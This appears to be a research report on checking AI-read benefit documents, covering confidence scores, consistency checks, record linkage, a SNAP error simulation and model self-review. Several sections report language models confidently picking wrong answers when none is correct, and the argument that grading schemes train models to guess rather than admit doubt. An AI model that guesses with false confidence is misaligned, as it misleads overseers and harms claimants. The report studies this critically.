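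This guarantee covers the wrong group of cases for referral. It applies to all stubs together, while the agency cares most about those with a single answer, because no person looks at them. Suppose 500 of 1,000 stubs yield a single answer. The guarantee allows about 100 misses in total, and if all of them fall among those 500, one in five automatic readings is wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that the relation between coverage guarantees and what decision makers want is unclear. A related method, Learn Then Test, suits referral better. It uses held-out cases to find a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases below a chosen limit, with a stated probability.

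Both methods assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. A new form breaks that assumption. If a payroll company redesigns its pay stubs, the sets for the new design might contain the right pay period only half the time. Once a fifth of claimants submit the new stubs, coverage would fall from 90% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. A new law can also break the assumption, even if the documents don't change. If overtime stops counting as income, a model trained under the old law will still count it, as confidently as before. Its answers will also still match those in the held-out cases, because those follow the old law too.

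The injury survey faced both kinds of change. In 2020 the bureau had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because these cases were new and numerous. It returned them to the software only after adding them to the training data. When a new classification of injuries took effect for the 2023 survey, the bureau had to convert its training data to the new codes. In both cases staff knew about the change in advance or could hardly miss it. Detecting an unannounced redesign by one payroll company would require continuous monitoring.

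An average guarantee can also hide bad results for a small group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 stubs are printed and 100 handwritten, and the set contains the right answer for 94% of the printed stubs and 54% of the handwritten ones. The total is 846 + 54 = 900 correct sets, which meets the promised 90%, but the sets miss the right answer for almost half of the people with handwritten stubs, who may well work for small employers or in casual jobs. The agency can calculate a separate cut-off for each group if it has enough held-out cases. With alpha at 0.1, each group needs at least nine to get any cut-off, and many more to get a stable one. The agency cannot do this for every kind of claimant, however. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee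 coverage for each individual type of case.

### Four confidence measures for language models

Conventional classifiers produce a probability for each answer. Researchers have tried several ways to get a confidence score from language models, which produce text.

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token. If it writes "1,045" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, the whole figure has a probability of about 0.96. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that this is the only confidence signal built into how a language model works. Companies that sell access to their models often restrict access to these probabilities, and a high probability doesn't necessarily mean that the model read the document well. *VERDICT* (2026)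 describes how a model can give a fluent, confident answer based on its knowledge of language without using the image at all. One test is to blank out the image and check whether the confidence stays high.

The user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "95% sure". This works with any model and adds almost no computation, but the model generates the number like any other text, so it may reflect how people usually write about their confidence rather than the chance that the answer is correct.

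**Agreement across repeated answers.** The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. The confidence score is the share of answers that match the most common one, so four matching answers out of five give a score of 0.8. Generating five answers takes five times as much computation as generating one, and allows only five possible scores.

**Semantic entropy.** Counting matching answers works for a wage but not for sentences, because "she resigned in March" and "she quit her job in March" would count as disagreement. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by meaning instead, using another language tool to judge whether two answers are equivalent. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, which is minus the sum of p × ln p, where p is each group's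 share of the answers. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If nine do, it is 0.33, and if the answers split five to five, it is 0.69. The method detected errors in free text better than token-level measures did, but it detects only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For a single figure on a form, it adds little to a count of matching answers.

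These measures can disagree about the same answer. Earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about which one works best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking of stated confidence and token probabilities can change with how researchers measure them, even when the answers are identical. An agency therefore needs to test its chosen measure on its own documents.

### Results on documents and legal questions

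Two experiments from 2026 compared confidence measures on business documents, which resemble the pay stubs and bills that benefit agencies receive. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, extract fields from real invoices and tested each measure on 267 of them. The model got about 27% of fields wrong. *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singapore bank OCBC, used two newer models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 500 real invoices, 200 synthetic invoices and 200 advertising order forms.

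| Measure | Kumar: AUROC | Kumar: ECE | Jin and colleagues: AUROC, range over six tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.245 | Not reported |
| Stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.163 | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| Agreement across five answers | 0.74 | 0.075 | 0.54 to 0.73 |

None of the measures separated right from wrong readings well, and in some tests they did little better than chance. In Kumar's test, agreement among repeated answers gave by far the best calibration but was only slightly better than the other measures at separating right from wrong readings. His explanation is that most extraction errors originate in the document. If an earlier program has garbled a figure from a poor scan, a language model can copy the error with high confidence. Jin and colleagues add that many errors are systematic. The model returns the same wrong value every time, so perfect agreement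 shows only that its answers are consistent.

Jin and colleagues tested how many fields a bank could approve automatically while keeping errors among them to at most 10%. Using the models' own stated confidence or agreement, the bank could never approve more than 7% of fields, and in most tests it could approve less than 2%. The target was hard to reach because only 52% to 64% of the extracted values were correct to begin with, under strict rules that counted a missing word in an address as an error. Still, a bank that relied on these scores would have had to check nearly everything by hand.

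Confidence scores improved a great deal when they drew on the document itself. Jin and colleagues trained a small model to combine stated confidence with other evidence, such as the sharpness of the print, the position of the value on the page and whether a second language model gave the same reading. They then used Learn Then Test to set the threshold. The bank could now approve 49% to 72% of fields with at most 10% errors. In one case, a language model mistook the time of printing for the date of issue with a stated confidence of 94%, while the combined score was 8%. With a limit of 5% errors, the bank could approve only 28% of fields on real invoices. An agency reading wages would want fewer errors than that, and would first need probably several hundred of its own documents with known answers to train the combined score.

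Kumar reached an AUROC of 0.93 with a similar combination. A simple statistical correction improved the calibration of his combined score, reducing its ECE from 0.199 to 0.034, but barely changed its AUROC, which measures how well the score sorts good readings from bad. An agency can therefore easily correct a score that is uniformly too high, but it needs new evidence to improve one that sorts poorly.

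The choice of language model matters too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, spatial puzzles, exact wording in books, and facts that no model could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, 0.103 each. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the two models in the bank's experiment. Stated confidence from the bank's other model, Qwen3.6-27B, was only slightly better at sorting, so the choice of Flash-Lite alone doesn't explain the bank's results.

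With legal questions, the evidence needed for a correct answer may also be missing. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, and asked which of several listed holdings (statements of what a court decided) the citation referred to. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six general language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. A benefit claim presents the same risk when the file lacks the document that would settle it but contains a similar one.

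Confidence scores did not reveal these wrong picks. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna's confidence averaged 91% when it chose a holding even though none was correct, and its ECE was 0.29. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When the questions moved to modern statutes, accuracy fell, but average stated confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10, with GPT-5.2 the highest. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 11 models, found that the models were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest ones. If cases are referred based on such scores, staff receive some they don't need to see and miss some they do.

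Confidence scores are more reliable when the system has the right document. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) gave models ten documents with each question. Calibration got worse when none of the ten supported the right answer, and became very good when just one did. The confidence of such a system is therefore least reliable when the file is incomplete, and an official can't tell from the score alone whether anything is missing.

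Demir also tested decision models, a newer kind of model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious one, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that had no right answer, but it also declined to answer 26% of those that had one. Combining two models worked better. When he accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but the share that went to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Assuming a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of all questions to a person, which would limit how much staff time an agency could save.

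### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this overconfidence to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting doubt scores zero, so a model does best by always guessing. Developers who select and train models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess when they are unsure.

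Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the established tests are scored. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost nine points, a guess with a chance p of being right would be worth p − 9 × (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 90%. A model would then score best by answering when it is more than 90% sure and declining otherwise.

An agency can easily make the same mistake when it buys software. In the referral example, software that decides all 1,000 claims gets 934 right, while software that refers 200 of them to a person gets only 784 right by itself. If the agency ranked products in a tender by the number of correct automatic decisions, it would choose the one that never refers claims and end up with 66 errors instead of 36.

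Demir's results partly support the argument. Jev's developers trained it to give probabilities that match outcomes, and it was the most cautious model in the test. But another decision model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, picked a holding in 61% of the questions that had no correct one, much like the general language models. How developers reward a model may explain much of its guessing, but evidently not all of it.

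A scoring rule that rewards doubt must also define doubt. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on questions based on the British government's advice website, counts a refusal or an admission of ignorance as declining to answer, but not an answer with a disclaimer, because official advice is full of disclaimers. The distinction also matters in a benefits office, where a draft decision with a warning at the bottom may go out like any other unless the warning blocks it from being sent.

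### A forged pay stub that raises no doubt

Suppose the claimant skillfully altered the pay stub in the earlier example to show $1,045 instead of $1,450. The print is sharp, the deductions add up, and the yearly total fits the monthly wage. A model reads $1,045 with high token probabilities and gives a confidence of 99%. Five more readings produce the same figure, so semantic entropy is zero. The figure is in its usual place on the page, and a second model also reads $1,045. Every measure in this section correctly indicates high confidence, because the stub does show $1,045.

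The scores estimate whether the software read the document correctly, but the agency needs to know what the claimant earned. Whether a score reflects accurate reading or actual earnings depends on the answers the developers used to calibrate it. If staff got those answers by reading the same stubs, the score can be perfectly calibrated and still carry no information about forgery. Suppose ten of the 1,000 claims in the referral example rest on forgeries this good, and all ten are among the 800 that the software decides. An audit that rereads the documents will find the same 16 errors as before, although 26 of the decisions are wrong.

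Calibrating against employers' wage records would help only a little. If 1% of clean, consistent stubs turn out to be false, the agency could lower its confidence in all such stubs from 99% to 98%. The scores would then be right on average, but honest and forged stubs would have the same score, so the agency would still not know which ones to refer.

Referring cases by confidence score may even favor forgers. An honest claimant who photographs a creased stub in bad light is likely to get a low score and a review, while someone who makes a clean stub on a computer gets neither.

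## Checking whether the file, the data and the decision agree

A confidence score applies to one reading of one document and does not reflect whether the figure fits the agency's other information. A consistency check compares two pieces of information that should agree and flags the case if they differ. The table applies five such checks to the claim used as an example throughout this report, in which the system recorded a monthly wage of $1,450 as $1,045. The checks are listed by how much evidence they need, starting with the least.

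| Check | Evidence it needs | Comparison in this claim | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid range | The entry alone | Does $1,045 lie between $0 and $10,000? | Passes |
| Rule linking fields | Other entries in the same record | 100 hours × $14.50 = $1,450, but the wage entry is $1,045 | Flag, if the system recorded the hours and the rate |
| Recalculation | The entries and the formula | 600 − 0.30 × 1,045 = 286.50, the amount paid | Passes |
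| Comparison with the source document | The pay stub | The stub shows $1,450 | Flag |
| Matching with other records | The employer's quarterly wage report | The report shows $4,350, but three months at $1,045 make $3,135 | Flag, once the report arrives |

Only the match with the employer's report is an outside check.

### Checks that use only the record

Statistical offices have run range checks and linking rules on survey forms for decades. The United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994) gives the example of an age that must lie between 0 and 120. A range check on wages would catch $145,000, the result of software missing the decimal point in $1,450.00. Swapped digits usually produce a believable number, so the check misses the error in our claim. The agency could narrow the range, but it would then flag more people whose wages really are unusual.

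Rules that link fields can catch a believable but wrong number if the record contains some redundancy. The claimant's pay stub shows 100 hours at $14.50. Software can multiply these to find that the wage is off by $405, but only if it extracts the hours and rate as well as the wage.

Scholtus (2012), in *Automatic editing with soft edits*, distinguishes hard edits, which are rules that allow no exceptions, from soft edits, which describe what is usual. A failed hard edit counts as an error, while a failed soft edit marks values that are suspicious but may be correct. Suppose the claimant's wage at her last renewal was $1,430. A soft edit that flags any fall of more than 25% would catch the $1,045, which is 27% lower. It would also flag a correct wage if a claimant's employer had just cut her hours, so the agency should investigate before changing anything.

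Treating a soft edit as a hard one does more harm in a benefits office than in a statistical office. Scotland's census has a hard edit that nobody under 17 can drive to school or work. National Records of Scotland's *Edit and Imputation* acknowledges that genuine cases may exist, but the census removes them because most such answers are mistakes. Losing a few true answers hardly affects a national table. A benefits agency that overwrote unusual but true answers would pay those people the wrong amount.

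A figure can also be suspicious because it changes too little. The United Nations volume describes how the US Department of Agriculture's statistics service tests for this in reports of slaughter weights, since a weight that hardly changes from week to week may have been copied from an earlier report. The same test might work for a self-employed claimant who reports exactly $820 every month.

Recalculating catches wrong formulas and outdated rates, but not a misread wage. New York City has begun using AI to help identify mismatches in calculations before anyone processes a food-aid case, according to an official quoted by ArcaMax. An ordinary program can do the arithmetic, so a language model is more useful for finding figures in scanned documents.

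Agencies can also check whether a decision agrees with the reason they gave for it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes this for CalFresh, California's food-aid program. Its software compares the reason in the agency's notice with the outcome, the facts of the case and a coded version of the eligibility rules. There is a conflict, for example, if the agency refused aid because of excess income but the recorded income is under the limit. The researchers had no access to the original case files, so they reconstructed the case details from published hearing decisions. Their data therefore cover only contested refusals and reductions, which may contain more contradictions than ordinary cases.

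### Fellegi–Holt: the fewest changes that satisfy every rule

A failed rule shows that the record contains a conflict, but not which field is wrong. In 1976 the statisticians Fellegi and Holt published a method for choosing which fields to change, in a paper that the United Nations volume reprints. The method finds the smallest set of fields that must change for the record to pass every rule. It is still used, for example in the Banff software, which Statistics Canada's *Error Localization* documents.

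Take a record of a nine-year-old who is married and listed as the spouse of the head of household, and two rules adapted from the 1976 article:

1. Nobody under 15 has ever been married.
2. Nobody who is currently unmarried is the spouse of the head of household.

The record breaks only rule 1. Changing "married" to "single" would fix that but break rule 2. To avoid going round in circles, the method first works out what the rules imply together. Anyone under 15 must be single, and a single person can't be the head's spouse, which gives another rule:

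3. Nobody under 15 is the spouse of the head of household.

The original record breaks rules 1 and 3. The method looks for the smallest set of fields that includes at least one from each broken rule. Age appears in both rules, and raising it to 15 or more makes the record pass. Any repair that keeps the age at nine has to change both marital status and relationship, so the method selects age.

Fellegi and Holt preferred the smallest change because it keeps as much of the original data as possible and, if errors are rare, is more likely to pick the field that is wrong. If each field is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, an error in the age alone is about 50 times as likely as errors in both other fields.

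The second reason fails when one mistake affects several fields. If a clerk typed the mother's marital status and relationship on her daughter's line, both entries are wrong and the age of nine is right. Changing the age would satisfy every rule but record a child as an adult, even though nothing in the record shows that the age was wrong.

The choice also depends on which other fields are in the record. An example from errorlocate, a package for the statistical language R, is a record of a married three-year-old who attends kindergarten. One rule requires married people to be at least 16, and another requires kindergarten children to be at most 6. Raising the age would break the kindergarten rule, so the smallest repair is to change the marital status. Without the kindergarten entry, changing either the age or the marital status would be an equally small repair. errorlocate's *Find errors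 in data* explains that users can give fields different weights, or lock a field so that the software never changes it. An agency that had seen a birth certificate could lock the age.

Redundancy helps the method identify which field is wrong. In the running claim, suppose the system also recorded a total of $5,800 for the first four months of the year, and the claimant's pay was the same each month. The wage of $1,045 conflicts with that total and with the hours and rate. Changing the wage to $1,450 resolves both conflicts, so the method picks the right field. If the record held only the wage, the number of months and the total, the method could just as easily change the total to $4,180.

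Spain's statistical institute tested the method by planting errors in survey data, an experiment also reported in the United Nations volume. In a field with strong links to others, the researchers planted 6,504 errors and the software made 6,495 changes, which improved the quality of the data. In a field with links to only one or two others, they planted 6,620 errors and the software made 1,832 changes, leaving at least 72% of the errors in place. The researchers found no improvement in that field and noted that the smallest change can alter a correct value as easily as a wrong one.

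*Automatic error localisation for categorical, continuous and integer data* explains that official statisticians usually treat a consistent record as free of error, as a working convention. In *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing*, Massoli (2026) offers a way to verify that a corrected record satisfies every rule, but adds that the accuracy of the new values needs a separate assessment.

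Fellegi and Holt thought an office should go back to the original form or the respondent whenever it could. Their computer corrections were for cases where there wasn't enough time or money for that, and usually copied the missing value from a similar record that had passed the checks. Copying helps preserve the overall distribution of the data, but an agency can't pay one claimant on the basis of another's wage. It can still use their method to decide which field to ask the claimant about first.

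### Comparing entries with the documents

An old way to check data entry is to have two people type in the same form and then compare the copies. If each typist independently gets 2% of wages wrong, both get the same wage wrong only about 4 times in 10,000. Shared errors, such as when a smudged digit misleads both typists, reduce the benefit.

Language models can now make this comparison. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte et al., 2025) describes a system that Portugal used for grants towards energy-saving home improvements. The program received about 80,000 applications with an average of eleven documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items per application. GPT-4o extracted details such as the invoice amount and the buyer's name. Software then compared these with the applicant's form, marked matching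 items as needing no verification, and told the reviewer to check mismatches by hand. A sample report flags solar panels listed as 3.1 kW on the form and 3.5 kW on the invoice. The system did not handle the format of about one document in ten, and it notified the reviewer of each one.

The researchers examined about 7,000 fields from 200 applications. They found the system's output accurate in 88% of the fields and judged that reviewers could skip the manual check in 76%. The 76% includes some wrong outputs, because the researchers also counted fields with mistakes that a reader could easily recognize, such as a misplaced digit. That standard would be too loose for a benefits agency, since the misplaced zero in the running claim costs $121.50 a month.

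Marques and colleagues report a "negligible false-positive rate", but they reverse the usual terms, calling it a false positive when the system overlooks a real discrepancy and a false negative when it flags an item that has nothing wrong with it. Their result therefore means that the system rarely overlooked a real discrepancy in the test. However, missed errors can be rare among all fields and still common among the fields that are wrong. If 70 of the 7,000 fields contained a real discrepancy and the system overlooked 35, those 35 would be only 0.5% of all fields but half of the errors. The developers had also given priority to reducing false alarms, because these add to the reviewers' work, and doing so usually means missing more errors.

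Reviewers became about 20% more productive after the system arrived, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. The fall in appeals may be a sign of fewer human mistakes, as the researchers believe, but these figures compare two periods with no control group, and reviewers who had already worked on the program for some time might have improved without the system. Some reviewers lost confidence in the system after seeing it make errors, most of which were minor or false alarms.

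### A simulation of AI flags in US food aid

American states have a new financial reason to try similar tools. The national payment error rate in SNAP was 10.6% in fiscal year 2025, or more than $10 billion, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*. This rate combines overpayments and underpayments, most of which are unintentional. From October 2027, most states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs. Nevada and West Virginia, like Michigan, have invested in AI that flags possible problems in food-aid cases, as Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems states are buying as untested.

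Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated how much such flags could achieve. The simulation starts from real errors, which state auditors found by re-examining random samples of cases. It covers 48 states and the District of Columbia, and compares three ways of choosing what staff should check before a payment goes out:

- **AI flags.** A language model compares the documents, the entered data and the calculation, and points to specific discrepancies. A reviewer spends five minutes on each flag.
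- **Risk scores.** A statistical model trained on audits from 2022 and 2023 ranks the 2024 cases by their probability of error. Reviewers start at the top and spend ten minutes on each part of the case, such as earned income.
- **Both together.** Reviewers check the flags first, beginning with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

Chohlas-Wood assumed that the model would flag 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors it flagged. For searches without a flag, the assumed success rate was 50%. No AI read any case file, so the results show what would follow if those figures held and are not evidence that any product reaches them.

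Of the 49 jurisdictions, 27 started at or above the 6% threshold. The table shows how many of those 27 each method brought below 6%, and how that number changed when Chohlas-Wood gave the AI better detection or more information.

| Method | Main assumptions | AI flags every detectable error | AI also has information from outside the file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI flags alone | 19 | 21 | 27 |
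| Risk scores alone | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both together | 26 | 27 | 27 |

In California, AI flags alone quickly bring the rate below the 6% threshold, while risk scores take about ten times as much staff time to do so. In Massachusetts, the rate stays above the threshold even if reviewers check every AI flag, because too many of the state's errors are of types that the AI cannot detect. Risk scores bring Massachusetts below 6%, but only with extensive reviewing. The combined method brings both states below 6% with much less staff time than risk scores alone.

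Where both methods reach the target, risk scores alone take a median of seven times as much reviewer time as the combination. Much of that gap comes from the assumption that checking a flag is quicker and more often successful than an open search. When Chohlas-Wood raised the assumed success rate of open searches from 50% to 80%, the ratio fell to 2.8. The combination still took less time in most places under every set of assumptions in the paper, so that finding seems more secure than the size of the gap.

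Several choices make the numbers optimistic. The public audit data leave out households that turned out to be ineligible, so most states start a few points below their official error rates. For the methods that search cases without a flag, Chohlas-Wood also used hindsight to pick the best set of case parts to check. Because the audits sample households that receive benefits, the simulation can't show whether AI flags would lead to more wrongful refusals. Michigan Public reports that the ACLU of Michigan has asked whether that state's tool makes more mistakes on complicated applications or those of second-language speakers. The simulation can't show that either, because it assumes a uniform 80%.

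### Errors that leave no trace in the file

An error of omission comes from a fact missing from the case file. Federal auditing rules require a stated cause for each error, and Chohlas-Wood used these causes to decide which errors an AI could detect. The examples here are variations on the running claim.

| Cause of the error | Could the AI detect it? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data entry error | Yes | The stub shows $1,450 and the database $1,045 |
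| Arithmetic error | Yes | The correct wage gives $165, but the decision says $156 |
| Agency disregarded reported information | Yes | The form mentions a second job, but nobody entered its wages |
| Agency failed to verify required information | Yes | The file contains no proof of the wage |
| Claimant did not report information | No | The claimant has a second job that the form does not mention |
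| Outside contact gave inaccurate information | No | The employer states the wrong wage on the phone |
| Agency acted on incorrect federal computer match | No | A federal database lists a pension that the claimant does not receive |

Chohlas-Wood describes these as broad assumptions about types of error. For instance, the AI can detect that a wage document is missing but can't determine what it would have shown.

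Suppose the system reads the wage correctly as $1,450, but the claimant also earns $500 a month in a second job that she has not mentioned. Her true income is $1,950, so she is due 600 − 0.30 × 1,950 = $15, but the system pays her $165. Its checks miss the error because the wage lies within its range, the hours and rate agree with it, the calculation is right, and the stub confirms the entry. A better language model would also miss the error, because the $500 is not in anything it reads. The omission may be honest, since she may not have known that she had to report casual work. Omissions can also lead to underpayment, because real food-aid programs take some housing costs into account and a claimant may forget to report a rent increase.

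This limits the share of errors that AI flags can remove. If the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of those, 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of detectable errors are corrected, and no undetectable ones are. A state with a 10% error rate has to remove 40% of its errors to reach 6%. If three quarters of its errors, measured in dollars, are detectable, AI flags remove 0.64 × 75% = 48% of the total, and the rate falls to 5.2%. If only half are detectable, they remove 32%, and the rate falls only to 6.8%, however much staff time the state adds.

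Perfect detection would raise the maximum from 64% to 80% of detectable errors. In the simulation, this helped only two more jurisdictions, while information about unreported and inaccurate facts helped eight. For a state like Massachusetts, a new source of evidence would help more than a more accurate model.

Some omissions leave indirect signs. If the claimant's rent is $1,600 and her declared income is $1,450, a soft edit could flag the case. She might have another job or be living on savings or help from her family. Soft edits and risk scores can suggest where to look, but they don't provide the missing $500 figure.

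Here the simulation probably overstates how well human reviewers correct errors. It assumes that a ten-minute search has a 50% chance of correcting every error in that part of the case, including omissions. But if a file doesn't mention a second job, even an experienced official can't find it by rereading the file, and neither can the AI. The official would have to phone the claimant or check another database, which would take time. The totals of 25 and 26 jurisdictions partly depend on this assumption. The combined method also doesn't search the unflagged parts of a case that has a flag, so a reviewer could correct a small data entry error and miss the undisclosed job in the same file. When Chohlas-Wood let reviewers search those parts too, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, usually at a higher cost.

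### Matching with other agencies' records

Employers' wage reports could reveal the second job. To use them, the agency has to find this claimant's reports in a database where her name may be spelled differently and her address may be out of date. The standard approach, summarized in *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020), goes back to a 1969 article by Fellegi and Sunter. For each field that two records share, it calculates how much more likely the observed agreement or disagreement would be if the records belonged to the same person than if they belonged to different people. It multiplies these ratios, ranks the pairs by the logarithm of the result, and accepts pairs above a threshold based on the error rate that the user will tolerate.

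These invented figures show how it works:

| Field | Agrees if same person | Agrees if different people | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full name | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 0.1 |
| Date of birth | 95% | 0.01% | 9,500 | 0.05 |
| Postal code | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 0.2 |

If the database covers a million people, including the claimant, the odds that a given record is hers are about one to a million before any comparison. If all three fields agree, the combined ratio is 900 × 9,500 × 800, or 6.84 billion, and the odds become 6,840 to 1 in favor. If the name and date of birth agree but the postal code differs, the ratio is 900 × 9,500 × 0.2, or 1.71 million, and the odds are only 1.7 to 1. The record may be the claimant's with an old address, or it may belong to a stranger with the same name and birthday. An agency that accepted such matches would be wrong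 more than a third of the time.

The multiplication assumes that the fields vary independently, which is not true within families. A mother and daughter with the same name and address match on both fields because they are related, but the method treats the matches as two separate coincidences. It would therefore overstate the chance that the mother's wages are the daughter's.

Requiring every field to agree exactly would prevent many false matches, but it would also miss true ones. When the agency misses a true match, it doesn't see the claimant's second job and finds nothing wrong with the file. *Multifile Partitioning for Record Linkage and Duplicate Detection* (2021) tests matching on simulated records that contain typing, scanning, phonetic and spelling errors. It allows for these errors by counting the letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other.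 "Jonson" becomes "Johnson" with one insertion, so the pair counts as a slight disagreement. A looser rule finds more of the claimant's records, but it also wrongly matches more records that belong to other people.

A correct match can still supply the wrong figure. Suppose the claimant left the second job at the end of March and applied in May. The latest wage report covers January to March and shows $1,500 from that employer. Software that divided this by three and added $500 to her current monthly income would cut her benefit from $165 to $15, even though she no longer earns that money. Robodebt's income averaging was a related mistake.

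Record matching therefore removes some errors and adds others, and a state's error rate may not show the net effect. The federal audit has a cause code for cases in which an agency acted on incorrect federal computer-match information that it did not have to verify. Auditors must record these errors but exclude them from the official error determination, so a bad match can cause a household to receive the wrong amount without affecting the rate that determines the state's penalty.

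More frequent matching also takes staff time. Vollers, in *Red states target SNAP fraud, errors under threat of costly federal penalties*, reports on proposals to verify food-aid recipients' eligibility as often as monthly, and warns that this might add to agencies' work without lowering error rates, especially if states don't pay for more staff. This is a forecast, and the effect probably depends on which records a state adds. Prompt wage reports could reveal many undisclosed jobs with ordinary employers, but not cash work that no employer reports, because that income is missing from both the wage records and the claimant's file.

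## Can a model review its own work?

The cheapest way to check a language model's output is to ask the same model to look at it again. An agency could do this with every wage the software reads and every letter it drafts, without extra staff or new records. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside help, such as a calculator, a search or a person. The argument for it has three premises:

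1. Checking an answer is easier than producing it.
2. The model can do the checking, which means telling its right answers from its wrong ones.
3. The model's mistakes in checking differ from its original mistakes, so a second look catches what the first one missed.

### When checking is easier

Some problems are much harder to solve than to check. In graph coloring, each point in a network must get one of a limited number of colors, and no two linked points can have the same color. Finding a coloring can take a long search, but checking one only means looking at each link in turn. Some agency work is similar. Writing a decision letter takes judgment, but checking that it covers every eligibility condition only takes a list. Reading a pay stub is different, because the model can only check the $1,045 by reading the same digits again.

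A language model may be bad at checking answers even when checking is easier in principle than producing them. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, note that the premise that checking is easier comes from the theory of computation, and doubt that it applies to a model that mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training data. They gave GPT-4, a leading model at the time, 100 puzzles of each of four kinds. These included the Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24; Blocksworld, which asks for a plan to rearrange blocks; and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with the names disguised. Either GPT-4 or an ordinary program checked each answer, and GPT-4 tried again if the checker rejected it.

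| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks its own answers | A program checks and reports only right or wrong | GPT-4 answers afresh up to 15 times and a program picks out a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four puzzles, mainly because GPT-4 rejected its own correct answers. In a separate test of 500 graph colorings, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, but a checker that rejected everything would have been right 76% of the time, because 382 were wrong. The last column suggests that detailed criticism added little, since GPT-4 did about as well by guessing repeatedly, as long as a reliable program selected the answer.

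### Gains and losses from a second look

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found the same problem on easier questions. They had GPT-4 answer 200 school math problems, criticize its answers and then answer again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where the wrong options often looked relevant. Earlier studies reported gains, but their researchers used the answer key to stop the process once the model was right. With the key, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, but an agency has no answer key for a new claim.

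Reviewing its own work can do more harm when a model is usually right, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer errors to fix. Suppose software decides 950 of 1,000 claims correctly, and its review corrects half of the 50 errors but spoils 4% of the right answers. The review fixes 25 claims and spoils 38, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.7%. It would break even if it spoiled about 2.6% of the right answers.

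Newer models do better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic puzzles, hard reasoning tasks, expert exam questions and word games. Pooled across the models, self-review improved results on every benchmark. The size of the gain varied a great deal, as these examples show:

| Model and task | Right at first | Right after self-review | Wrong answers corrected (share of all questions) | Right answers spoiled (share of all questions) |
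| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, logic puzzles | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.75% | 13.25% |
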